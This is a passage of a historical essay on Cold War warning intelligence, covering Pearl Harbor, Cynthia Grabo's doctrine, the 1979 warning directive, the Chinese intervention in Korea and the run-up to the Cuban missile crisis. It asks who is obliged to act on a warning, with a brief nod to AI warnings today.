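# Cold War warning and the decision-maker who was expected to act on it

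## What a warning was and who was meant to receive it

Warning intelligence is intelligence work that looks for signs of a coming attack and reports them while there is still time to respond. The United States built a permanent organization for it in the early years of the Cold War, and its allies had their own arrangements. The people who ran these systems assumed that there was a president or commander with the power to order a response, and they expected him to order one if the warning was good. Whether anyone holds that position for warnings about artificial intelligence is an open question in 2026, and it helps to know first what the position involved when governments thought someone held it.

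Intelligence officers use *producer* for the analyst or agency that collects and judges information and issues a warning. The *consumer*, or customer, is the official or commander for whom the producer writes. Anyone on the distribution list counts as a consumer. An *obligated decision-maker* is a consumer named in advance who has authority over the response and must answer for acting or not acting. Cold War writers did not use this phrase, though they usually had such a person in mind.

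### Pearl Harbor and the lesson drawn from it

On the morning of 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and sank or damaged 21 ships in less than two hours. Sherkow (2018), in *Can Pearl Harbor Teach Lessons for the Organizations and Companies of Today*, reports 2,403 deaths and counts nine formal investigations in the years that followed. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), drawn from both houses of Congress, conducted the last one.

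A month after the committee reported, an official at the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, reviewed the committee's findings on intelligence. The resulting paper, *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), suggests that the commanders in Hawaii had some warning. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, in an operation code-named Magic, though little of that traffic went to Hawaii. But Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the Army's forces there, had other warnings between them: dispatches from Washington, reports that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, radio intelligence that had lost track of several aircraft carriers, and, on the morning of the attack, a radar contact more than 130 miles out. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range reconnaissance, and Kimmel assumed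 that the Army had its guns, fighters and aircraft warning service on alert.

Kimmel heard about the destruction of codes four times between 3 and 6 December but did not tell Short, because he did not think it vital. Short testified that no other information would have affected him more, and that he would have ordered a more serious alert if he had known. Some evidence suggests that the news had reached him by another route. The Navy Department in Washington made a similar assumption when it sent Kimmel the reports, taking for granted that he would see what they meant. The committee could not establish who in Washington had read which Magic message, because nobody had kept a record. If a superior said he had never seen a message, the junior officer who had delivered it could not prove otherwise.

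The committee held the two commands in Hawaii ultimately responsible. It judged that Kimmel and Short had enough information to make a correct estimate, and doubted that anyone could say what they would have done with more. (Roberta Wohlstetter later argued instead that irrelevant reports had obscured the true signals.) The committee also set out 25 principles, drafted by its assistant counsel Edward Morgan. Several call for central authority and clearly allocated responsibility in handling intelligence. Others, as Sherkow adapts them, concern command: whoever issues an order must check that it is carried out, an organization must be able to find out where it failed and who was responsible, and responsibility and authority should go together. They had not gone together in 1941, when, Morgan observed, nobody below the highest ranks had any real authority to act.

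Congress centralized intelligence the next year, when it created the CIA. It had no comparably simple way to make a consumer act.

### The system and its vocabulary

Warning became a specialty only after the Second World War. Cynthia Grabo's short 1987 guide, *Warning Intelligence*, traces it to the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when small informal groups began to list the things a country does before it starts a war. Grabo worked on strategic warning for some thirty years, including the whole life of the Watch Committee, the interagency body that began meeting within weeks of the North Korean attack of June 1950 and lasted until 1975. The effort grew out of a fear that the next surprise attack, like Japan's, would come without a declaration of war, and with weapons that left much less time to respond.

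According to Patton's article in the CIA's own journal, *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a staff of 25 screened incoming reports from Friday to Monday, and the agencies held their own meetings on Tuesday. The committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. The printed report went out on Friday. In an emergency the committee could move much faster, and its conclusions sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after members were called to meet. But the regular report went to "responsible government officials" and other recipients around the world, and nothing in the routine made any one of them responsible for acting on it.

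The staff looked for *indicators*, the steps that an adversary would probably take before attacking. An *indication* is evidence that the adversary is taking one of these steps. "Moscow prepares its civil defense" would be an indicator, and closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, Patton's examples of what an embassy employee might notice, would be indications. Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they are ready for hostilities. Grabo's definition was looser and included steps that they merely might take. Patton's lists ran in four stages, from long-range military build-up, which need not mean war, to actions that would immediately precede an attack. The warnings were to escalate in the same way. The first might convey only unease, a later one that war could be near if certain further things happened, and the last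 a conviction that the attack was coming.

*Strategic warning* is intelligence, issued at any time before hostilities begin, that an enemy may start them. An analyst can give it months before a probable attack. *Tactical warning* is notice that an attack has already been launched. The reports of code-burning in 1941 were material for strategic warning, and the radar contact was tactical warning. The distinction is not always clear. Grabo wondered which label would fit a warning issued on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, wants the profession to give up both terms because they cause misunderstanding. They are still useful here because who can respond, and how, depends on how much time is left.

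An *alert level* is a numbered or named state of readiness that, once declared, triggers measures agreed beforehand. Short had three to choose from in Hawaii and had ordered the lowest, a precaution against sabotage. The best-known Cold War scale is DEFCON (defense readiness condition), which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff introduced in 1959 and could set for all forces or for a single command. DEFCON 5 is normal peacetime readiness. At DEFCON 4, intelligence staffs watch more closely and bases tighten their security. DEFCON 3 raises forces above normal readiness, DEFCON 2 raises them to just short of the maximum, and DEFCON 1 is maximum readiness, for a war that is imminent or has begun. A change of DEFCON is therefore a response to a warning, not direct evidence about the enemy.

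### Grabo's doctrine

Grabo explained the warning system's purpose in a classified manual that the Defense Intelligence Agency issued in three volumes between 1972 and 1974. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a condensed public version, starts from the claim that a warning is a judgment of probability. It is "an intangible, an abstraction, a theory, a deduction, a perception, a belief." Nobody can prove in advance an event that depends on what other people decide. Even in the last week of August 1939, when almost everyone in Europe could see that war was coming, nobody could have proved it. Officials under threat still want a yes or a no, and some demand proof that cannot exist. Grabo thought they had to learn to accept less certainty.

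Grabo also claimed that the attack on Pearl Harbor, the North Korean invasion and the closing of the Berlin border in 1961 had each been very probable, but that Americans had not known it. This is the weak part of her argument, because any event looks probable once it has happened. She half conceded this when she said that the point can be demonstrated to the satisfaction of "some." But she could show that nobody had prepared, which is good evidence of how unlikely officials thought these events were.

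The uncertainty also makes false alarms hard to count. A *false alarm* is a warning of an attack that nobody was preparing or launching. If an adversary prepares an attack and then calls it off, the warning was right, though from outside the two cases can look the same. Morgan had rejected the view that repeated warnings dull the people who receive them. Sherkow paraphrases him as saying that nine wasted trips by a fire engine do less harm than hesitation over the tenth call. That holds for fire engines, but mobilizing an army nine times is much more expensive, and a consumer who hesitates at the tenth warning may be acting reasonably.

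Grabo explained why good facts often fail to persuade by comparing a warning case to a trial, where presenting the evidence is one stage and the decision of judge and jury is another. A strong case can fail because other witnesses dispute the main one, an eyewitness proves unreliable, or important witnesses are missing. The evidence may be largely circumstantial, and the defendant may have behaved well in recent years and have no clear motive. The jurors may have read about the case in the newspapers, or the judge may refuse to admit something important. Each of these problems has a counterpart in intelligence, and the most dangerous is probably the defendant's good recent record. Grabo also reported that in past crises the most accurate judgments had often come from a minority scattered through all the agencies, and that bringing in more people tended to dilute a judgment for the sake of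 unanimity.

Unlike a jury, which must return a verdict or tell the judge that it cannot, a policymaker who has heard the evidence may turn to other business.

Grabo treated it as an axiom that a warning exists only once it reaches the policymaker, who must also "know that he has been warned." She drew mostly practical advice for producers from this. A busy official may read only the first paragraph, so an ominous phrase deep in a long report does not serve as a warning. Writing that the adversary *can* attack if he chooses may even reassure the official, because it suggests that the adversary has not yet chosen to. Producers must also repeat their warnings. Grabo recalled a senior colleague saying that when an analyst reminded a policymaker of an earlier warning, the standard reply was that the analyst had not said it often enough, or loud enough. In the 1987 guide, she added that the decision-maker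 must trust the people who warn him enough to take action.

The last step was action, because a warning is meant to create a conviction that leads to a response. If a needed response does not follow, the effort is in vain, however good the analysis. She wrote that soldiers whose commander ignored a correct prediction are "just as dead." But she did not want a response to everything. The Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 posed no military threat to the United States or NATO, and she thought a military reply was neither needed nor desirable.

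Grabo never quite resolved a tension in this doctrine. She measured a warning's success by what the policymaker does, but addressed nearly all her instructions to the analyst, who does not control that. If the policymaker has missed the message, she wrote, it is quite likely not his fault. This focus makes sense in a textbook for analysts, since they were the people she could teach. But an analyst who does everything she asks still depends on the policymaker's willingness to act. Half a century later, Proctor directs explicit warnings to decision-makers "with the authority and responsibility to act," so the doctrine still depends on there being such people.

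### Kent, Kendall and how close a warner should stand

If a warning has to convince, its producer needs to know the consumer's mind, and he may then start writing what the consumer wants to read. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's office for national estimates, ended his 1949 book, *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, with this problem. Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, quotes Kent's rule that intelligence must be "close enough" to policy, plans and operations to get the most guidance, but "not so close" that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgment.

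Kent thought too much distance from policymakers was more dangerous than too little. He still wanted intelligence producers in a separate organization, because he saw administrative cures for most of the problems of working under a policy chief but none for the habit of bending analysis to that chief's wishes and fears. He saw intelligence as a service whose officers should stand behind the "doers" with the book open at the right page, and should analyze alternative courses only on request and without indicating a choice. He knew that policymakers doubted intelligence people would take responsibility for their assessments, and joked that the intelligence officer of the Light Brigade must have been high on the list of survivors at Balaclava.

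Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a Latin American branch in the same new intelligence organization, reviewed the book that year and attacked the whole conception. He accused Kent and official Washington of a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction." They treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine," he complained, and thought the job of intelligence was to read it out. Kendall wanted analysts to tell leaders what they could change. He thought analysts should, for example, name the factors that would decide whether General de Gaulle came to power and explain how outsiders could influence them, rather than predict that he would come to power in six months. He also wanted intelligence to serve "politically responsible laymen" rather than a layer of bureaucratic planners, and he thought it absurd that research on foreign affairs should stop whenever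 it led into American politics.

Davis doubts that the two men ever really debated. Kent thanked Kendall for reading his manuscript and then, as far as Davis can tell, ignored the review. In the 1960s and 1970s most CIA analysts shared Kent's fear of corruption, and Kent himself came to speak more of independence and less of guidance. It was not until the 1980s that Robert Gates, then head of CIA analysis, pushed analysts back toward policymakers.

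Kendall was right on one point about warning. An official who hears only that an attack is probable may do nothing because he does not know what to do. An analyst who can say which preparations or diplomatic moves would affect the outcome gives him something to use. But, as Kent feared, an analyst who has recommended a response has a stake in it, and his next warning will look like advocacy. Neither man proposed to place an obligation on policymakers. Kent only told them that if they ignored considered judgments in favor of intuition, they were turning their backs on reason and the scientific method.

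### The directive of 1979

By the end of the 1970s, a directive of a few pages set out the American rules on warning. *National Intelligence Warning* (DCID 1/5) took effect on 23 May 1979, signed by Stansfield Turner, who as Director of Central Intelligence led the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies. It defines warning as the measures the intelligence agencies take, and the information they produce, "to avoid surprise to the President, the NSC, and the Armed Forces" by foreign events of major importance to American security. (The NSC is the National Security Council, which advises the President on foreign and military policy.) By this definition a warning succeeds if those people are not surprised, whereas Grabo had counted it a success only if it led to action.

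The definition covers strategic but not tactical warning. According to Turner, strategic warning could arrive at any time before hostilities began, and tactical warning at any time from the launch of an attack until it reached its target. The Defense Department ran tactical warning through its own systems within the military command.

All the duties that follow fall on producers. Everyone in the intelligence agencies is responsible for detecting developments that call for a warning and for passing the alert on promptly, without waiting for coordination when the matter is urgent. A new National Intelligence Officer for Warning oversees the analysis and recommends warnings for the Director to issue. When time is short, this officer may warn the President and the Council directly and inform the Director at the same time. The officer must also consider other interpretations of the evidence, which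 Grabo's scattered minority would have welcomed. The officers for particular regions and subjects must review possible warning situations at least once a month, and each agency must appoint someone to work only on warning.

No clause requires the President or the Council to acknowledge a warning, meet about it, decide anything, or give a reason for not deciding. No clause requires the producers to record who has read a warning, either, although the lack of such a record had troubled the Pearl Harbor committee 33 years earlier.

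Turner's directive did not require the President to act on a strategic warning, but little should be read into the omission. Turner worked for the President and took his authority from the National Security Act of 1947 and an executive order, and a subordinate cannot use a directive to impose duties on his chief. He may well have thought a president's response was too obvious to mention. If officials did expect the President to act, however, that expectation had to come from outside the directive.

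### Authority, duty and means

An official who receives a warning may have *authority*, the legal power to order a response. He may have a *duty* to respond, meaning that somebody can hold him to account if he does not. He may or may not have the *means*, which include forces, a workable plan and enough time to use them. In the Cold War these three came from different sources, though people easily assume that an official who has the first also has the others.

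As commander in chief under the Constitution, the President clearly has the authority to move the fleet, but the Constitution does not specify which intelligence reports oblige him to do so. The National Security Council, which Turner listed alongside the President, can only advise.

Command responsibility comes closest to a duty to act on a warning, because a military commander answers for the safety and readiness of his own forces. Jan Goldman, who edited Grabo's manual, noted that below the national level warning typically runs between two individuals, a commander and his senior intelligence officer, while at the national level responsibilities are more diffuse. The Pearl Harbor committee held Kimmel to the standard of a commander. The Central Intelligence Group quotes its finding that, once he had been warned of war, ignoring what radio intelligence implied about the carriers was "not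 in keeping with his responsibility" as fleet commander. Grabo thought that he also had the means to act, and that a full search with the available reconnaissance would have avoided the disaster. Kimmel always maintained that he had too few patrol aircraft for such a search. If he was right, he had the authority and the duty to act but lacked the means.

Alliances add a promise to other states, but it is looser than people tend to remember. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the members regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and each then takes "such action as it deems necessary." Article 5 applies only once an attack has happened. Under Article 4, members agree to consult when one of them is threatened, so a strategic warning on its own commits an ally only to consult.

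Standing plans settle in advance what each alert level involves, including which units move and how soon. The decision-maker then has to choose whether to declare a level, rather than invent a response under pressure. But a plan can also prepare forces for the wrong threat. In November 1941 Short declared one of his alerts, which prepared the Army for sabotage rather than for an air attack.

Inquiries show what a warning's recipient was expected to do, but only afterwards. President Roosevelt appointed the Roberts Commission (1942) within two weeks of Pearl Harbor to establish whether "derelictions of duty or errors of judgment" had contributed to the Japanese success. It found dereliction by both Kimmel and Short, according to the Star-Advertiser, a Honolulu newspaper. The congressional committee of 1946 classed both men's errors as errors of judgment, according to a press report of the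 time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Dereliction means that a commander neglected what he was told to do, whereas an error of judgment means that he tried to do it and got it wrong. The disagreement between the two bodies suggests that nobody had spelled out beforehand what a "war warning" obliged its recipient to do.

Turner's directive gives his officer for warning a heavy duty to speak but no authority over the response. That authority belongs to the President, who has no written duty to use it. Someone who receives tactical warning usually lacks the means to act on it. In Grabo's account, it allows virtually no time to redeploy defensive forces or plan a reply, so the recipient can do little beyond what others have already prepared.

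## The Chinese intervention in Korea, 1950

Grabo illustrated her principles with a case from early in her career. In the autumn of 1950, China threatened to enter the Korean War, massed troops on the border, sent some across, and a month later attacked in force. American intelligence officers followed much of this as it happened. Grabo thought the episode was remembered as a great intelligence failure because "no action was taken" on what they reported. Nobody halted the advance toward China or prepared a defense in case the Chinese attacked.

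North Korea invaded the South in June. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded American forces in the Far East and the United Nations force in Korea, landed troops behind the invaders at Inchon on 15 September. The North Koreans retreated over the 38th parallel, the line between the two states. If MacArthur followed them far enough, he would reach the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from Manchuria, in northeastern China.

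### Threats and estimates in October

On 3 October, Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, gave the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, a message. Two days later, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950) relayed it to American posts abroad. China would send troops to help defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. As relayed, the threat was unusually precise, with a trigger anyone could observe. Zhou's own words may have been looser. In the summary attached to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he tells Panikkar that China will "take charge of the issue" and that he wants a peaceful settlement through the United Nations.

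Thompson records in *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)* that the State Department forwarded the warning to the Army the same day. Webb asked his posts for anything that might show what the Chinese or the Soviets intended, so he was treating the warning as a report to check against others.

American troops crossed the parallel, and Beijing declared publicly that China could not "stand idly by." On 13 October, Wilkinson (1950) reported in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State* that the statement had upset the gold market but had not changed the general opinion in Hong Kong that China would stay out. He asked Washington to pass the telegram to MacArthur's command.

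The Joint Intelligence Indications Committee, an interagency body in Washington, had taken up the question two days earlier, with Grabo present for Army intelligence. Its *Report of Indications of Soviet-Communist Intentions* (1950) lists China's plans for Korea second, after the readiness of the Soviet armed forces and before Indochina and the East German elections. The members could not determine "conclusively" whether the Chinese would intervene, but the experienced troops in Manchuria and the repeated threats still indicated "a possibility." They estimated the field forces in Manchuria at 155,000. They noted, as a possible sign against immediate hostilities, that an American reconnaissance flight had found several Chinese cities brightly lit, with no attempt at a blackout. The report went to the State Department, the heads of the intelligence agencies, and the intelligence officers of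 the overseas commands, apparently including MacArthur's, but the President was not on the distribution list.

Truman got a firmer answer from the CIA. He had asked for a set of estimates on the region, and on 12 October he received *Critical Situations in the Far East* (*ORE 58 50*), in which the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force concurred. In the extract that Teaching American History prints, the analysts find "no convincing indications" that China means to intervene on a full scale. They add that the most favorable time to intervene has passed, and conclude that intervention is "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviets decide on a global war. The estimate's distribution list includes the President's office, the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

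Three days later, Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compiled the record, *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (Bradley, 1950), from the Washington party's notes. According to this record, MacArthur opened by predicting that formal resistance would end by Thanksgiving, and he hoped to have the Eighth Army, his main ground force, back in Japan by Christmas. The conversation covered railroads, elections and currency before Truman asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference. "Very little," MacArthur replied. He put Chinese strength in Manchuria at 300,000, with no air force, and thought that only 50,000 or 60,000 men could cross the Yalu. If they tried to reach Pyongyang, the northern capital, he expected "the greatest slaughter." Truman's adviser Averell Harriman asked the next question,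 which was about war criminals. Later Bradley asked whether a division could leave for Europe by January, and MacArthur promised him one.

Grabo remarked that Truman and MacArthur had both brought incorrect assessments to the meeting. But Truman's matched what his intelligence agencies had just told him, and MacArthur's reasoning was close to theirs. They all thought China had missed its chance, because it would have gained most by entering the war in the summer. That reasoning would be sensible if China wanted an easy victory, but it does not fit Zhou's message. He had threatened to respond if American troops crossed the parallel, which they had not done in the summer.

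### Contact, a lull and a second attack

According to Vanderpool's *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, four Chinese armies attacked on 25 October, and the United Nations units fell back to defensive positions. Grabo dates the first detection of Chinese troops to about the 26th. James Schnabel's official Army history, reprinted on the website Korean War Online, quotes an assessment made on 28 October, after Chinese soldiers had appeared in Korea. Its author still argued that "the auspicious time for intervention has long since passed."

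By the second week of November, newspapers were reporting the Chinese presence in Korea. *Chinese Intervention in Korea* (1950), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, described a long telephone call between Truman and his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, and cited unnamed associates who said the President was deeply concerned. MacArthur had denounced the Chinese move as one of the most offensive acts of lawlessness in history. Truman and MacArthur therefore both knew that Chinese troops were fighting in Korea, regardless of what they had read.

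In early November 1950, American intelligence analysts did not know how many Chinese troops were in Korea or what they had come to do. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), an estimate of 8 November, put Chinese strength in North Korea at 30,000 to 40,000. A day later, General MacArthur's spokesman spoke of possibly 60,000 troops in the fighting and another 50 divisions in Manchuria, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *60,000 Chinese Troops Involved, Says MacArthur* (1950). He also used the term "Chinese Communist army" for the first time, having previously said "alien Communist forces." Schnabel writes in Korean War Online's *The Threshold of Victory* that intelligence experts wondered whether the Chinese were saving face, bluffing or seriously trying to defeat MacArthur, but they agreed that Chinese armies had massed along the Yalu.

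On 15 November the interagency committee reached the judgment that Grabo regarded as the real warning. She did not quote it, but described it as a substantial warning that major intervention was likely, though perhaps not as clear, loud or unequivocal as it might have been. Nobody could say, then or later, who had read it, how many had believed it or how much weight it had carried. The committee was probably the Joint Intelligence Indications Committee, whose October meeting she had attended. On 21 November the Joint Intelligence Indications Committee wrote that Chinese capabilities for military action in Korea "continue to increase." Grabo later warned analysts against this kind of statement about an adversary's capabilities.

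MacArthur resumed his advance in late November, and the Chinese attacked in much greater strength. Grabo dates this offensive to 26 November, while the U.S. Army's official history gives 25–28 November.

### How good the warning was

Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, cites a claim by three other writers that American intelligence had "unambiguous warning" in the Korean War and that leaders failed to recognize it because they were pursuing other policies. The documents of October and November 1950 do not support this claim for the Chinese intervention. In October, the committee judged intervention possible and the CIA judged it improbable. The judgment of 15 November may have been firmer, but it came only about ten days before the offensive. Grabo did not call it unequivocal, even though she had worked for the body that probably wrote it and so had some reason to remember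 it favorably.

The estimates of Chinese troop numbers were worse than the wording of the warnings. According to the U.S. Army's history, China had more than 400,000 troops in Manchuria close to Korea by mid-October. The committee's estimate at the time was 155,000, though it covered only field forces. MacArthur's estimate of 300,000 was closer, but he wrongly assumed that few of them could cross the river. By the Army's reckoning, a Chinese army at full strength normally had three divisions of about 10,000 men each, so the four armies that attacked on 25 October could have had around 120,000 men. Two weeks later, the CIA's estimate was a third of that or less. Grabo admitted that analysts had been slow to accept the build-up and had underestimated its size. An estimate of 40,000 gave a commander much less reason to stop than one of 120,000 would have.

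But this only partly excuses the people who received the estimates. Grabo complained that nobody had prepared for a major attack, even though everyone accepted that one was possible. After 25 October, nobody needed an intelligence estimate to know that Chinese divisions were in the field. Pausing to prepare defensive positions would have delayed MacArthur and perhaps lost him some territory, but advancing without a pause put his whole force at risk if the estimates were wrong.

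### Who could have ordered a halt

Truman could have stopped the advance as commander in chief, and MacArthur could have stopped it on his own authority. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, could have changed the instructions they sent MacArthur. United Nations members could object, but the Security Council had placed their troops under American command.

MacArthur's authority to enter North Korea was originally based on the assumption that China would stay out. According to Schnabel's history on Korean War Online, the State and Defense Departments had agreed that he should occupy the North if it collapsed and neither Russia nor China intervened. The Joint Chiefs authorized him to cross the parallel on 27 September, and the General Assembly tacitly confirmed this on 7 October. The Marshall Foundation (2017) argues that his drive north exceeded his United Nations mandate, but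 he seems to have had permission for the crossing itself. Nobody withdrew that permission when China intervened, and it was still in force in February 1951, as Schnabel notes in a later chapter on Korean War Online.

MacArthur's advance was harder to justify near the border. The September instructions barred non-Korean ground troops, "as a matter of policy," from the areas along the Soviet and Manchurian frontiers. On 24 October, the day before the Chinese attack, he ordered his commanders to drive forward with all possible speed and all their forces. Schnabel, in the chapter reprinted by Korean War Online, calls the order "extraordinary" and says it conflicted with the Joint Chiefs' instructions. The Chiefs were apprehensive by the end of October, but MacArthur kept his plan to advance to the border with all his forces.

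MacArthur wanted to bomb the bridges over the Yalu. In a telegram to him on 6 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) said they feared that the Chinese, and even the Soviets, might take this as an attack on Manchuria and that the war would grow "to a most dangerous degree." They still let him go ahead, provided that "you still find such action essential to safety of your forces." They did set limits, forbidding him to bomb dams or power plants on the river and telling him to take extreme care not to violate Manchurian airspace. But they left the decision that worried them most, whether to bomb the bridges, to his judgment.

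The Chiefs also depended on MacArthur for the facts. In the same telegram they observed that the situation he described had changed considerably since his last report, told him that they must hear of important changes as they occurred, and repeated their request for an estimate. Relying on him for information made it hard for them to contradict him. His recent success at Inchon made it harder still because, as Schnabel writes in Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, it had dramatically justified his confidence in his own plan. According to Vanderpool, when MacArthur resumed the advance in late November, the Chiefs told him that United Nations members feared a "major clash" with the Chinese. They presented this as other governments' concern and did not order him to stop.

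Because authority was divided in this way, each side could leave the decision to the other. Washington could treat the safety of the troops as a matter for the commander on the spot, and MacArthur could take the absence of an order to halt as approval. MacArthur had everything he needed to stop the advance, so he could not have pleaded a lack of means, as Kimmel could for 1941.

### The staff officer who might have persuaded him

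Grabo claimed that a single staff officer could have significantly changed the course of events if his warning had "carried conviction" with MacArthur at the right time, whatever the agencies in Washington had concluded. She was right that the power lay with MacArthur. Washington was deferring to him, so changing his mind would probably have been enough.

It is harder to believe that any such officer existed. P. K. Rose, in a CIA article that Korean War Online reprints, describes MacArthur as a general who had few doubts about his own judgment and had surrounded himself for over a decade with officers who shared his high opinion of it. MacArthur thought little of Chinese soldiers, and his command adopted the same view. An officer who disagreed would have had to overcome that view with little support from the official figures.

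By 6 November MacArthur thought the danger serious enough to tell Washington that his forces' safety required bombing the bridges. He had come to believe something close to what Grabo's officer would have told him, and he responded by attacking the bridges and then, within three weeks, resuming the advance. Grabo assumed that a commander who believed the warning would go on the defensive. MacArthur seems to have thought he could deal with the Chinese by bombing and by finishing the war quickly. To change his mind, the officer would have had to persuade him that this plan would fail, which is a judgment about American strategy as much as about Chinese intentions.

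### The cost

On 28 November MacArthur asked the Joint Chiefs for Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. Their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had offered 33,000 men in July, and Washington had declined, partly on MacArthur's advice. The Army had also promised MacArthur 33,000 replacements for his losses. According to Schnabel's account on Korean War Online, it estimated that it could ship 23,000 in December. MacArthur's force was still on the defensive in late January 1951, two months after he had expected the fighting to be over. In late February it was approaching the 38th parallel from the south for the second time, having lost all the ground it had taken north of the parallel.

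Acheson then asked the Secretary of Defense, George Marshall, to consider limiting how far MacArthur could advance under the September directive. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April. Later that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent his successor, General Matthew Ridgway, a single compilation of his instructions, which rescinded any earlier directive that conflicted with it.

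## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he announced his response within a week. The case comes much closer than Korea to what Grabo thought a warning should achieve, because the person with the power to respond received the warning, believed it and acted. But officials in Washington had been discussing the possibility of missiles since August, and for five weeks American reconnaissance aircraft had avoided the part of the island where the missiles were.

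Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959. In April 1961 he defeated a force of exiles that the CIA had landed at the Bay of Pigs, and the Kennedy administration then turned to Mongoose, a secret program of subversion. In *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, Holland (2005) argues that Mongoose helped bring on the crisis by giving Castro some reason to fear an American invasion.

### McCone's suspicion

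Soviet ships began to unload military equipment in Cuba in the last week of July. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, written soon after the crisis, CIA officer Richard Lehman (1962) reported that the agency suspected an arms delivery because the ships behaved like others that had carried Soviet weapons abroad. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a new Pentagon body, thought the traffic was ordinary trade. Their dispute kept the first report out of the government's daily intelligence bulletin for six days. Kennedy did not have to wait for it, because his own daily summary, the President's Intelligence Checklist, reported on 4 August that eleven Soviet ships were on their way and probably carried arms.

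Some of Kennedy's advisers were harder to convince. The CIA's internal investigation, *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962), reports that on 29 August General Maxwell Taylor, his military adviser, told a CIA officer he had seen no hard evidence of weapons and thought Soviet aid to Cuba was purely economic. On the same day an American aircraft photographed Soviet antiaircraft missile sites across western Cuba.

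John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, had gone further than his own analysts. He was a wealthy Republican businessman whom many in Kennedy's administration distrusted. On 10 August he told a meeting of senior officials that the Soviets might put medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba, and he repeated this to the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, on 21 August and to Kennedy over the next two days. He thought the Soviets knew they were behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up, and that they could justify missiles in Cuba by pointing to the American ones in Italy and Turkey. In Holland's account, McCone then weakened his case by proposing a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro.

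On 23 August Kennedy responded to McCone's warning by ordering several measures, including a study of what it would mean if missiles in Cuba could reach the United States. Lehman notes that the missile units had barely started to leave the Soviet Union. McCone had therefore given the President a strategic warning, in person, before there was anything to photograph. McCone then left to get married and spent most of September on the French Riviera.

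The antiaircraft missiles were SA-2s, the type that had brought down an American spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. Most officials took the discovery calmly. The Soviets had promised or delivered the same missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, and an American estimate of 1 August had said that Cuba might get them too. McCone cabled from the Riviera on 10 September that he found such expensive defenses hard to explain unless the Soviets meant to hide something they would install later. He was right about what was coming but seems to have been wrong about the purpose of the SA-2s. According to Holland, the Soviets wanted them to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that camouflage would be enough to hide the nuclear missiles.

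### What Kennedy promised in September

Kennedy saw the SA-2s mainly as a domestic problem, with congressional elections due on 6 November. On 31 August Senator Kenneth Keating, a New York Republican, claimed there might be Soviet rocket installations in Cuba. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, Keating later refused to give McCone details, and Kennedy's cabinet was more inclined to dismiss the idea because his claims were partisan.

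The White House answered on 4 September with a statement, reprinted in JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, in which Kennedy confirmed that Cuba had antiaircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles. He said that he had no evidence of offensive missiles capable of striking other countries, and that the gravest issues would arise if any appeared. Keating and other Republicans kept up the attack, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons* (1982). On 13 September Kennedy told a press conference that the recent shipments were not a serious threat, but that if Cuba became an offensive Soviet base, the United States would do whatever it must to protect its security.

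This publicly committed him to act on a trigger he had chosen himself. He probably did not expect to have to honor the commitment, since the August estimate had predicted that the Soviets would go on sending only defensive weapons. Lehman reckoned that the first ballistic missiles had probably reached Cuba between 7 and 15 September.

### The limits on U-2 flights

The surest way to find out was to send a U-2, the high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft that usually photographed Cuba twice a month. But on 30 August a U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace, and about ten days later China shot down another, flown by a pilot based in Taiwan. If the Cubans or the Soviets shot one down over Cuba, it would be the third incident in a few weeks.

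On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave the committee that chose U-2 targets half an hour to answer three questions: how important it was to fly over Cuban soil, how much would be lost if the aircraft stayed offshore, and whether anyone planning the missions might want to provoke an incident. Holland traces the last question to the Bay of Pigs. Bundy and Rusk believed that the CIA and the Pentagon had trapped Kennedy then, and they wanted to prevent it from happening again.

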